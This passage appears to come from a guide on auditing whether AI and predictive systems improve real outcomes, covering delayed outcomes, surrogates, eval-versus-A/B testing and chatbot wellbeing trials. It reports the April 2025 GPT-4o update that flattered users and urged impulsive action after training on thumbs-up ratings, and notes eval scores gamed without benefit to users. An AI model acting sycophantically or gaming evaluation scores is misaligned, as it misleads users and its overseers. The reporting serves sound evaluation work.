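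Elmer and colleagues tested the experts on 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts recognised them well, and even their lowest estimate of the chance of recovery was in the 25% to 50% range. They were also consistent when they reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later. But neither test shows whether a patient given less than a 1% chance would have died if treatment had continued. Confirming that for one type of patient would mean continuing treatment for about 300 such patients and seeing none recover.

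### What to record instead

For each patient, the auditor needs the score, whether the doctor saw it, what treatment the doctor chose and when, and what happened next. Without the treatment decision, the auditor cannot tell a correct prediction from a self-fulfilling one. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating predictions, decisions and outcomes together.

The auditor also needs patients whose clinicians didn't see the scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians have access to the model, as in a holdout. The software still calculates every score but hides it from clinicians without access. The first invented hospital would then have these results for 200 patients in each group.

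| | Doctors see the scores | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Untreated, 10 of 100 survive | Treated, 40 of 100 survive |
| Group B | Treated, 80 of 100 survive | Treated, 80 of 100 survive |
| All deaths | 110 | 80 |

The bottom row shows the effect of the model, and the group A row shows survival under each decision. Detecting an effect this large with 80% power would take only about 30 group A patients on each side, before any correction for clustering. At the second hospital, where alerts cut deaths from 40% to 20%, about 80 flagged patients on each side would be enough. Most real effects are smaller and would need more patients.

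The hospital can also retrain its model on the patients whose scores were hidden, since the model hasn't affected their treatment. Better still, it can use the outcomes under each decision to build a model that predicts survival with and without treatment. For group A, such a model would predict 40% survival with treatment and 10% without, showing that these patients can benefit from treatment.

Hiding a model's scores from some doctors is less informative after a cardiac arrest, because doctors withdraw life support even without a model. Comparing doctors who saw the scores with those who didn't would show whether the model changed how many patients woke, but not how many would have woken if no one had withdrawn treatment. Countries where law or custom discourages withdrawal provide better evidence on that question. Even there, Elmer and colleagues caution, doctors may give less intensive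 treatment to patients they expect to die.

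## Outcomes that take months or years to arrive

A lender may wait three years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a cancer screening programme may wait decades to learn whether it prevents deaths. An AI system used in either setting keeps making decisions in the meantime, and its record can look good only because most of the bad results haven't happened yet.

### A growing lender's default rate

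A hypothetical lender makes 1,000 three-year loans at the start of its first year, 2,000 at the start of its second and 4,000 at the start of its third. Of the loans made each year, 1% default in their first year, 4% in their second and 3% in their third, for a total of 8%. The table shows the lender's records at the end of the third year.

| Loans made in | Number of loans | Defaults in the loans' first year | Defaults in their second year | Defaults in their third year | Defaults so far |
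|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Year 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 80 | Not yet known | 100 |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 40 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 40 |

The lender has had 220 defaults on 7,000 loans, so its headline default rate is 3.1%, although 8% of the loans will eventually default. More than half of the loans have only been through their first year, when default is least likely.

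Now suppose the lender adopted a new scoring model in year three, and its borrowers are twice as likely to default in every year of the loan. The newest loans then have 80 defaults instead of 40, and the headline rate is 3.7%. A manager could easily dismiss such a small rise, even though 640 of the 4,000 new loans will eventually default instead of 320.

Comparing loans of equal age reveals the change. In their first year, 1% of the older loans defaulted, compared with 2% of the new ones. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

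The headline rate can also cause a false alarm. If the lender had kept its old model and stopped lending after year three, the rate would have risen from 3.1% to 6.3% a year later and 8% the year after that, even though no loan had become riskier.

Comparing loans at the same age removes the distortion caused by growth, but it is still a before-and-after comparison, and a recession in year three could have doubled defaults under either model. Splitting applicants at random between the two models would solve this problem, because the recession would affect both groups. Random assignment wouldn't help if the new model came with a payment holiday that pushed defaults from the first year into the second. The auditor would have to keep following the loans to detect the later defaults.

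### Follow-up that is still incomplete

Statisticians call a record *censored* when follow-up stops before the outcome is known. In the table, 5,860 loans are censored because they haven't defaulted but still could. The headline rate counts them all as repaid.

Leaving out the unfinished loans is worse, because a default is known as soon as it happens, while a repayment is known only at the end of the third year. The finished loans therefore consist of 220 defaults and 920 repayments, a default rate of 19%.

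A better method uses each loan for as long as the lender has observed it:

1. All 7,000 loans have completed their first year, and 70 defaulted, so 99% survived it.
2. Of the older loans, 2,970 entered their second year and 120 of these defaulted, so 96.0% survived it.
3. Of the oldest loans, 950 entered their third year and 30 of these defaulted, so 96.8% survived it.

Multiplying the three gives 0.99 × 0.960 × 0.968 = 0.92. The estimated default rate is therefore 8%, which is correct even though 84% of the loans are unfinished. Medical researchers use a version of this calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, for patients who joined a study at different times.

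The method assumes that newer loans will behave like older ones. If the riskier model were used in year three, the method would give 8.5% for the whole book, when the true figure is 12.6%. An auditor should therefore calculate the figure separately for each model. For the new model she has only the first year's result, and no statistical method can recover the other two years' results from these records.

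Censoring also distorts the estimate when people drop out for reasons related to the outcome. If patients stop coming to a clinic because they are too ill to travel, results based on the remaining patients will look too good.

Teams that monitor a live system sometimes use the model's own predictions in place of outcomes that have not yet arrived. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each pending case at the model's predicted probability until the true outcome arrives. They show that the error in this estimate depends on how well calibrated the predictions are. In their tests on real datasets, the correction in some settings recovered the share of true cases that a model catches, but it only partly corrected other measures.

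The approach can keep a dashboard stable, but it gives poor evidence that the model works. If the lender's new model predicts an 8% default rate for borrowers whose real rate is 16%, the interim estimate will contain the same error until the defaults come in.

### Five years of a breast screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is a medical audit whose main outcome took time to arrive. Between 12 April 2021 and 7 December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women who came for breast screening to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more.

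| Published | What the researchers counted | With AI | Standard reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening, first 80,020 women | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| March 2025 | Cancers found at screening, all women | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| January 2026 | Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

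*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the results of a planned safety check. The risk was that a single radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. The researchers could have halted the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000, but it was 6 per 1,000. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on all the women. Radiologists using AI had found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings.

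Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness, and finding them, which doctors call overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and screening is partly meant to prevent them.

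*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancer results four years and nine months after the first woman joined the study. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for saving radiologists' time. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. That limit is equivalent to about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women.

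The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the 12% difference as a reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), said the study was "not powered to show superiority". The difference in aggressive subtypes (43 against 59) looks larger, but a rough confidence interval for it also includes no difference.

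Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, and a gap of 65 is wider than chance would usually produce. AI may have helped find many of the extra cancers one screening round earlier than standard screening would have, and others may be overdiagnosed.

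Sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but that difference can't settle this. Adding 76 harmless cancers to the standard group's results would raise its sensitivity to 78.4%, even if AI prevented no interval cancers. The types of cancer are more informative. Hernström and colleagues found more high-grade in situ cancers (early cancers that haven't spread into surrounding tissue) with AI, but no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to be harmless. Lång and colleagues expect later screening rounds to show whether the extra detections level off.

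It is unknown whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths. Lång and colleagues don't list deaths from breast cancer among the trial's outcomes, and the trial would have been too small to detect an effect on them. If 2 in 1,000 women normally died of breast cancer over ten years, detecting a 10% fall would require about 740,000 women in each group. Such trials also take many years. AuntMinnie's *Earlier breast screening shows mortality benefit* describes a British trial of screening without AI that followed 160,000 women for 23 years. Women who started annual screening at about 40 had a 25% lower risk of dying of breast cancer at ten years, but the difference had disappeared at later follow-ups.

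Waiting longer may not help in Sweden. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many regions there have already started using AI in screening. If women in the standard group have AI-supported screening from now on, any difference in deaths between the groups will shrink.

### Prentice's condition and a fatal exception

When deaths take too long to count, researchers use interval cancers as a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for a slow outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. His central condition is that, once a patient's surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment she had tells a doctor nothing more about her eventual outcome:

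P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the slow outcome. The treatment's whole effect on Y has to pass through S. In an invented example, a drug makes a blood test normal in more patients.

| | Without the drug | With the drug, condition holds | With the drug, condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a normal test | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Death rate with a normal test | 2% | 2% | 5% |
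| Death rate with an abnormal test | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Death rate overall | 6% | 4% | 7% |

In the last column, the drug has a side effect that kills an extra 3% of patients whatever their test result. The test results are as good as in the middle column, but more patients die. An auditor can't tell the two columns apart until the deaths occur, so they can never confirm the condition from the early data alone.

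Something similar happened in cardiology. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives, and randomised only patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

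The extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them didn't repair the damaged heart, and the drugs could cause fatal rhythms. An auditor who had only the heart recordings would have approved the drugs. Interval cancers are more closely connected to deaths than extra heartbeats were, but counting them could still mislead an auditor if AI mostly prevents the ones that doctors would have cured anyway.

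### Combining early measurements

A treatment may affect the long-term outcome in ways that one early measurement doesn't capture but another does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) therefore proposes combining several early measurements. Researchers use older data, in which the long-term outcome is already known, to build a model that predicts it from those measurements. They then use the model to predict the outcome for both groups in a new experiment and compare the average predictions.

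For simplicity, suppose the invented lender uses only one early measurement, which is whether a borrower misses a payment in the first six months. Among its past borrowers, 30% of those who missed one defaulted within three years, compared with 4% of those who didn't. The lender now assigns applicants at random to its old or new scoring model. Six months later, 15% of the old model's borrowers have missed a payment, compared with 10% of the new model's.

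- Old model: 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 4% = 7.9% predicted defaults
- New model: 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 4% = 6.6% predicted defaults

The estimated effect is a 1.3 percentage point drop in the default rate, and the lender gets this estimate after six months instead of three years. It depends on three assumptions.

The comparison between the models has to be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's condition has to hold for the early measurements taken together. It would fail if the new model approved larger loans that people can afford for six months but not for three years. The link between early and late results also has to be the same in the old data and the new experiment. A recession could change that link by raising defaults among people who had paid on time so far.

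The lender could also break the link between early payments and later default. If it starts phoning borrowers approved by the new model the day before each payment is due, fewer will miss a payment, but their finances will be no better. A larger share of those who pay on time will then later default.

Athey and colleagues tried their method on a job training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. That standard error assumes the surrogate assumptions are true, so it leaves out the uncertainty about them, which is often the largest. An auditor can partly test the assumptions by using the six-month data to predict defaults at one year, then checking the prediction when the year is up.

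### Predicting the effect of a change

Companies that run language-model products change them so often that even a delay of a few weeks is a burden. A team that has rewritten a chatbot's instructions can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what they do. It can instead run an offline evaluation, or eval, which scores a sample of the chatbot's answers before any user sees them, often with a second language model as the judge. The eval is much quicker, so teams would like to release changes based on its results alone.

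*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), by Mårten Schultzberg of the music-streaming company Spotify, works out what would justify releasing a change based only on eval scores. A team making that decision needs to know whether past changes that raised the eval score also improved users' results. Developers usually check whether an eval's scores agree with human ratings of the same answers, which doesn't show this. The scores need to predict the effect of a change, not the outcome of an individual user. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from medical research, and proves that neither it nor Prentice's condition implies the other.

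His proof uses an example like this one, in which every change raises the score by either 1 or 2 points and a coin toss decides whether users' results get one point better or one point worse. Prentice's condition can hold perfectly within each change, because the whole effect passes through the score. Higher scores simply help users after some changes and hurt them after others, so the team can't tell from the size of a score gain whether the next change will help. An eval may also capture only part of how a change affects any one user but still be a good guide, if its gains have matched users' gains from one change to the next.

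Irregular heartbeats failed in the same way as a proxy for death in CAST. They predicted which patients would die, but a drug's effect on these heartbeats didn't predict its effect on deaths.

To measure trial-level surrogacy, the team needs a set of past changes, each with an eval result and an A/B result. It can then calculate R², the share of the variation in users' gains that a straight-line prediction from the eval gains explains. But both results contain sampling noise, which makes the link look weaker than it is:

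observed R² = true R² × [V₁ / (V₁ + N₁)] × [V₂ / (V₂ + N₂)]

V₁ is the variance of the true eval effects across changes, and N₁ is the variance of the noise in measuring them. V₂ and N₂ are the same quantities for the A/B tests. In Schultzberg's example of a customer support chatbot, V₁ is 4 and N₁ is 1, so the first bracket is 0.8. V₂ and N₂ are both 0.09, so the second is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, and a team that didn't correct for the noise might abandon a useful eval.

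The team can correct for measurement noise by subtracting its known variance from the observed variances before calculating R². This works only if the errors in the two measurements are uncorrelated. They may be correlated if the team scores the same conversations that it uses in the A/B test. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.98. With an estimate that inflated, the team would release too many harmful changes.

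Even a good eval may replace only a minority of A/B tests. In the chatbot example, the team accepts at most a 10% risk that a released change fails to help users. With a true R² of 0.6, it can skip the A/B test and release a change if the eval score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, or drop the change if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. These cases make up 14% and 6% of changes, so four out of five still need an A/B test.

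If the language model that marks a chatbot's answers is biased, marking more answers only makes the wrong result more precise. In Schultzberg's example, the model recognises 90% of good answers from the old chatbot but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because it marks down the new style. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. To find this bias, people have to mark samples of answers from both versions.

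Mixing different kinds of change can also create a false link between an eval and users' results. If model replacements tend to have large effects on both measures and minor wording edits have small ones, the eval may seem to predict users' results across all the changes even if it predicts nothing within either kind. Schultzberg constructs a case where R² is zero in each of two groups and 0.81 in the combined data.

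### Keeping the link visible

Once the team starts releasing high-scoring changes without A/B tests, it tests only changes with middling scores and no longer learns how the high-scoring ones affect users. If developers find ways to raise the score that don't help anybody, the highest scores may stop predicting benefits to users while the test results look much as before. A lender has the same problem when it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

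The solution is also similar. The team picks a random share of the changes it would otherwise release untested, and runs an A/B test on each while releasing it. These audit experiments add little delay, because the new version goes out anyway and only a small group of users stays on the old one.

Schultzberg simulated a case in which very large eval gains stopped benefiting users. Without audits, 31% of the changes that the team released on eval results alone failed to help, although the release rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. Auditing 40% of the changes released on eval results alone detected it in 96%, typically after three or four rounds of changes. That audit rate is high, but the simulated team released only about 19 changes per round without testing them, so a much lower rate would have produced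 very few results.

Changes chosen because they scored highest on an eval need the most scrutiny. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study searches for new materials and machine-learning designs in which a predictive model picks the best of many candidates. They prove that a model with an almost perfect R² can still pick the worst candidate, because the search favors the candidates that the model overestimates most. They recommend letting the model choose from a fresh set of candidates many times and measuring only the winners. In their experiments, the results of this audit had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with how well the searches did in use, given enough measurements, compared with as low as 0.33 for R². A product team that writes twenty versions of a prompt and keeps the highest scorer should likewise base its audits on past winners.

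Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. He used one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but R² was only 0.023 after correction for noise. The calculated threshold for adopting a headline without a test was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline needed an A/B test.

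The rule didn't approve anything on the strength of a useless eval, which is reassuring. Schultzberg chose an eval that measured clarity to predict clicks, which often increase when text withholds information, so the eval's failure isn't evidence that evals in general are useless. One designed to predict clicks might have done much better.

Predicting A/B results is only part of an outcome audit, because clicks and one-week results are themselves early measurements. A change that improves them could still leave users worse off after a year. To check in the same way whether effects on these early measurements predict effects after a year, a company would need dozens or hundreds of past changes with year-long follow-up, which few are likely to have. Medicine has the same difficulty, since showing that effects on interval cancers predict effects on deaths would take many screening trials that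 measured both.

### Results for a version that has been replaced

Slow results often describe an outdated version of a system. The Penda Health trial in Kenya tested GPT-4o as it stood in May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had released newer models. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial reported its interval cancer results.

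Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. When they ran them, the researchers already knew which women had been diagnosed with cancer. The table shows how many mammograms got a score of 10, the score that led to a second reading in MASAI.

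| Mammograms scoring 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All mammograms | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |

The newer version was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found without AI, but no better at recognising those they had missed or couldn't yet see. Since MASAI's main outcome was interval cancers, the comparison gives little reason to expect a better result from version 2.1. Although the two versions gave a score of 10 to almost the same number of interval cancers, the newer one raised 23 to that score and lowered 24 from it, so a woman's chance of a second reading could depend on which version her clinic used.

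MASAI's researchers plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the software on them. This would quickly show whether an update has made the software worse at scoring images. It can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, or whether they would find a cancer that the old version had scored low.

Ma and Zhao argue that trust in a predictive model should lapse whenever developers retrain it. That is sensible for the model's predictions, but an audit also measures things that retraining may not change. Tracing the steps from a system's output to the outcome helps an auditor work out which findings still apply.

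| Finding about the old version | When it carries over | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which people the system flags | If the new version flags nearly the same people | Run both versions on stored cases |
| How staff respond | If the flags are about as frequent, reliable and easy to read | Record decisions during a short live trial |
| Whether the resulting action helps | If it reaches similar people | Compare the newly flagged people with those flagged before |
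| The effect on the outcome | If the other findings carry over | Randomise between the old and new versions |

Penda's clinicians often didn't fully follow alerts that gave sound advice. A more accurate model wouldn't fix that by itself, so this is probably the trial's most lasting finding. The estimate of the effect on patients is less likely to hold up, because newer models might give different advice and clinicians might come to trust it more.

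When an update changes few decisions, an auditor can test it with far fewer patients by randomising only the cases where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the two versions of a hospital tool give the same result for 97% of patients. If staff see only a flag, and nothing else about the software has changed, the update can affect only the other 3%. Suppose it cuts bad outcomes among them from 20% to 15%. Detecting this with 80% power takes about 1,800 of these patients, or about 60,000 admissions. If the hospital randomised everyone instead, and 5% of all patients normally had a bad outcome, it would need about 650,000 patients.

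This shortcut doesn't suit tools that give written advice. Two versions of a language model rarely produce the same text, so nearly every case would count as a disagreement. The auditor would first have to decide which differences in wording could change what a clinician does.

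## Measuring the wellbeing of users

An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot or a social media app leaves its users better off has to ask them, because nobody routinely records how people feel about their lives the way hospitals record deaths and lenders record defaults. Users' answers also change with exams, break-ups, the weather and the news, so the effect of one app is hard to isolate. The company that runs the app usually holds the only accurate record of how much each person used it.

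### Engagement, approval, preference and wellbeing

Companies have plenty of data about how people respond to their products, but most of it measures something other than wellbeing.

| Measure | What it records | Usual source | Why it can differ from wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How often and how long people use the product | Company logs | People can keep using something they no longer enjoy |
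| Satisfaction with a reply | Whether a user liked one answer | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Flattery is pleasant |
| Stated preference | What people say they would choose, or want in return for giving the product up | Surveys and paid offers | People may not know what life without it is like |
| Wellbeing | How people feel and how their lives are going | Questionnaires, repeated over weeks or months | This is the goal, though the answers can be wrong |

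A company can collect the first two measures within hours of releasing an update. Measuring wellbeing takes weeks, so companies are constantly tempted to use the quick measures as surrogates for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

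OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check. It notes that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, safety checks and an A/B test on a small number of users, and asked expert staff to try the model. The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Results were good in the A/B test and most of the offline tests, but some of the experts said the model felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the launch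 process. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal a problem with the update, because the developers had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings as an outcome in the test. The other outcomes also measured approval or engagement, and none measured what happened to users after they closed the chat. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an earlier post in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

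The episode doesn't show that the update lowered anyone's wellbeing. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, so most users had it for a few days at most, while standard wellbeing questionnaires often ask about the past two weeks. OpenAI judged the update by the model's answers, which seems right, because urging an angry person to act on impulse is a fault even if a later survey finds no change in the average user's wellbeing.

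### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists call a questionnaire validated if they have checked that its items give consistent results and that its scores agree with other evidence, such as a diagnosis of depression. Three widely used validated questionnaires show the choices an auditor has.

| Scale | Form | Sample item | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 Well-Being Index | Five statements about the past two weeks, converted to a score from 0 to 100 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Relationships, and dependence on the product |
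| Satisfaction With Life Scale | Five statements about life as a whole, each rated from 1 to 7 | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | Most changes that last only a few weeks |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, short version | Eight statements, each rated from "never" to "often" | "I lack companionship" | Whether the companionship comes from people |

The short UCLA loneliness scale can miss isolation among chatbot users. One item is "I can find companionship when I want it". Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening and sees nobody could honestly agree, and would then score as less lonely than before. The psychologists who developed the scale in 1987 had no reason to consider this. An auditor can detect it by also asking how many times the person met a friend or relative in the past week.

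Dependence also needs its own questions, such as whether people feel distressed when they can't use the chatbot or have tried to cut down and failed. A user can become happier and more dependent at the same time, which a single combined score would hide.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial of chatbot use in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial alongside an automated analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, and the researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day.

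The researchers randomly assigned each person to use the chatbot through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss prescribed personal topics, prescribed non-personal topics or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

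The trial's findings don't all have the same support.

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent | Random assignment |
| People given a voice chatbot at first appeared less lonely and less dependent than people given text | Random assignment, unless the analysis adjusts for time spent |
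| The advantage of voice shrank among people who used the chatbot most | Partly correlation, because people chose how long to talk |
| People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with others | Correlation |

Adjusting for time spent with a chatbot can bias a randomised comparison because the type of chatbot may affect who talks for longest. If an engaging voice draws lonely people into long conversations and text doesn't, heavy users of voice will tend to be lonelier than heavy users of text, so comparing the two groups won't isolate the effect of the voice.

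Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of chatbot use but couldn't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely. News reports about heavy use and loneliness relied on the correlation in the last row of the table, which could arise because chatbots isolate people, because isolated people use chatbots more, or both. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes research finding that people often turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and that continued use could then isolate them further.

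Suppose that 100 lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and 100 others score 30, and that a chatbot changes nobody's score. Seventy of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with 20 of the others. The heavy users' average loneliness is then 53 and the light users' is 38. This 15-point gap exists only because lonely people were more likely to use the chatbot heavily.

In the example, adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes this gap, but it doesn't account for changes during the study. Somebody whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and so start talking to the chatbot for an hour a night.

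To find the effect of time spent, researchers have to vary it at random, which they could do by sending daily reminders to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If the reminders raised average use from 5 to 10 minutes a day and final loneliness by 0.5 points, the estimated effect would be 0.1 points for each extra daily minute. This estimate assumes that the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use, and it applies only to people who respond to them. It therefore gives little evidence about people who talk for three hours a day, since the reminders would probably not affect them.

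### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

A larger trial varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend to its users (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta, by adding or subtracting a fixed set of numbers in its internal calculations. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and shared stories about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant.

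The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single conversation and took a final survey a month later. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones in the four-week group, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Users' rating | Average difference (friendlier minus colder) | Change over the four weeks |
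|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from about 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3) | Stable |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |

A single-session test of the friendlier versions would have overestimated how engaging users found them a month later by a factor of nearly three. People also became more attached as the appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern also studied in gambling and drug use. They found no discernible benefit to emotional or social health from four weeks of conversations.

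The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. Participants talked for a few minutes at a time, when the researchers asked them to, so the results may not apply to someone who seeks out a companion at night. In the four-week group, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. If the single-conversation group was similar, many of its members could have kept using other chatbots during the study, which would hide part of any effect.

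The moderately friendly versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment. On the researchers' scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), the median commercial or open model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Auditors therefore can't assume that these questions arise only with the most extreme companion products.

### Chatbots compared with people, games and nothing

Results also depend on what the comparison group does instead. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief was temporary. In a six-week study, college students with a companion app designed to support wellbeing improved more, emotionally and in general wellbeing, than those without it. That is the most favourable of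 these results, but students who get a wellness app may expect to feel better, an expectation that a comparison group with no app doesn't share.

Human company can be a stricter baseline for judging a chatbot's effect on loneliness. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which people who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely over time, while people who texted a very supportive chatbot did not. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* discusses what appears to be the same experiment and notes that the human pairs had first met briefly in person. It was also unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The prior meeting or a lack of chatbot memory could have favoured the human pairs.

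In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. With about 90 people in each group, the study had 80% power only for effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is large for an app.

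*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service, twice about a year apart. People who kept using AI companions had lower wellbeing later, apparently because they spent less time with other people. A year is long enough for friendships to fade, but four weeks may not be. Use was not randomly assigned, however, so the same pattern could have appeared because people whose social lives were already shrinking were more likely to keep using companions.

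### Paying people to leave Facebook

All the chatbot trials above asked people to use a product. Researchers can also pay existing users to stop, which tests the effect on people who chose the product for themselves. The best-known example is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), which recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in 2018 and asked how much money each would want to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the roughly 1,700 people who would accept $102 or less and paid them to deactivate for the four weeks before the midterm elections.

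Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent less time online overall and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They also knew less about the news. Their wellbeing, measured with an index that combined happiness, life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and similar items, rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

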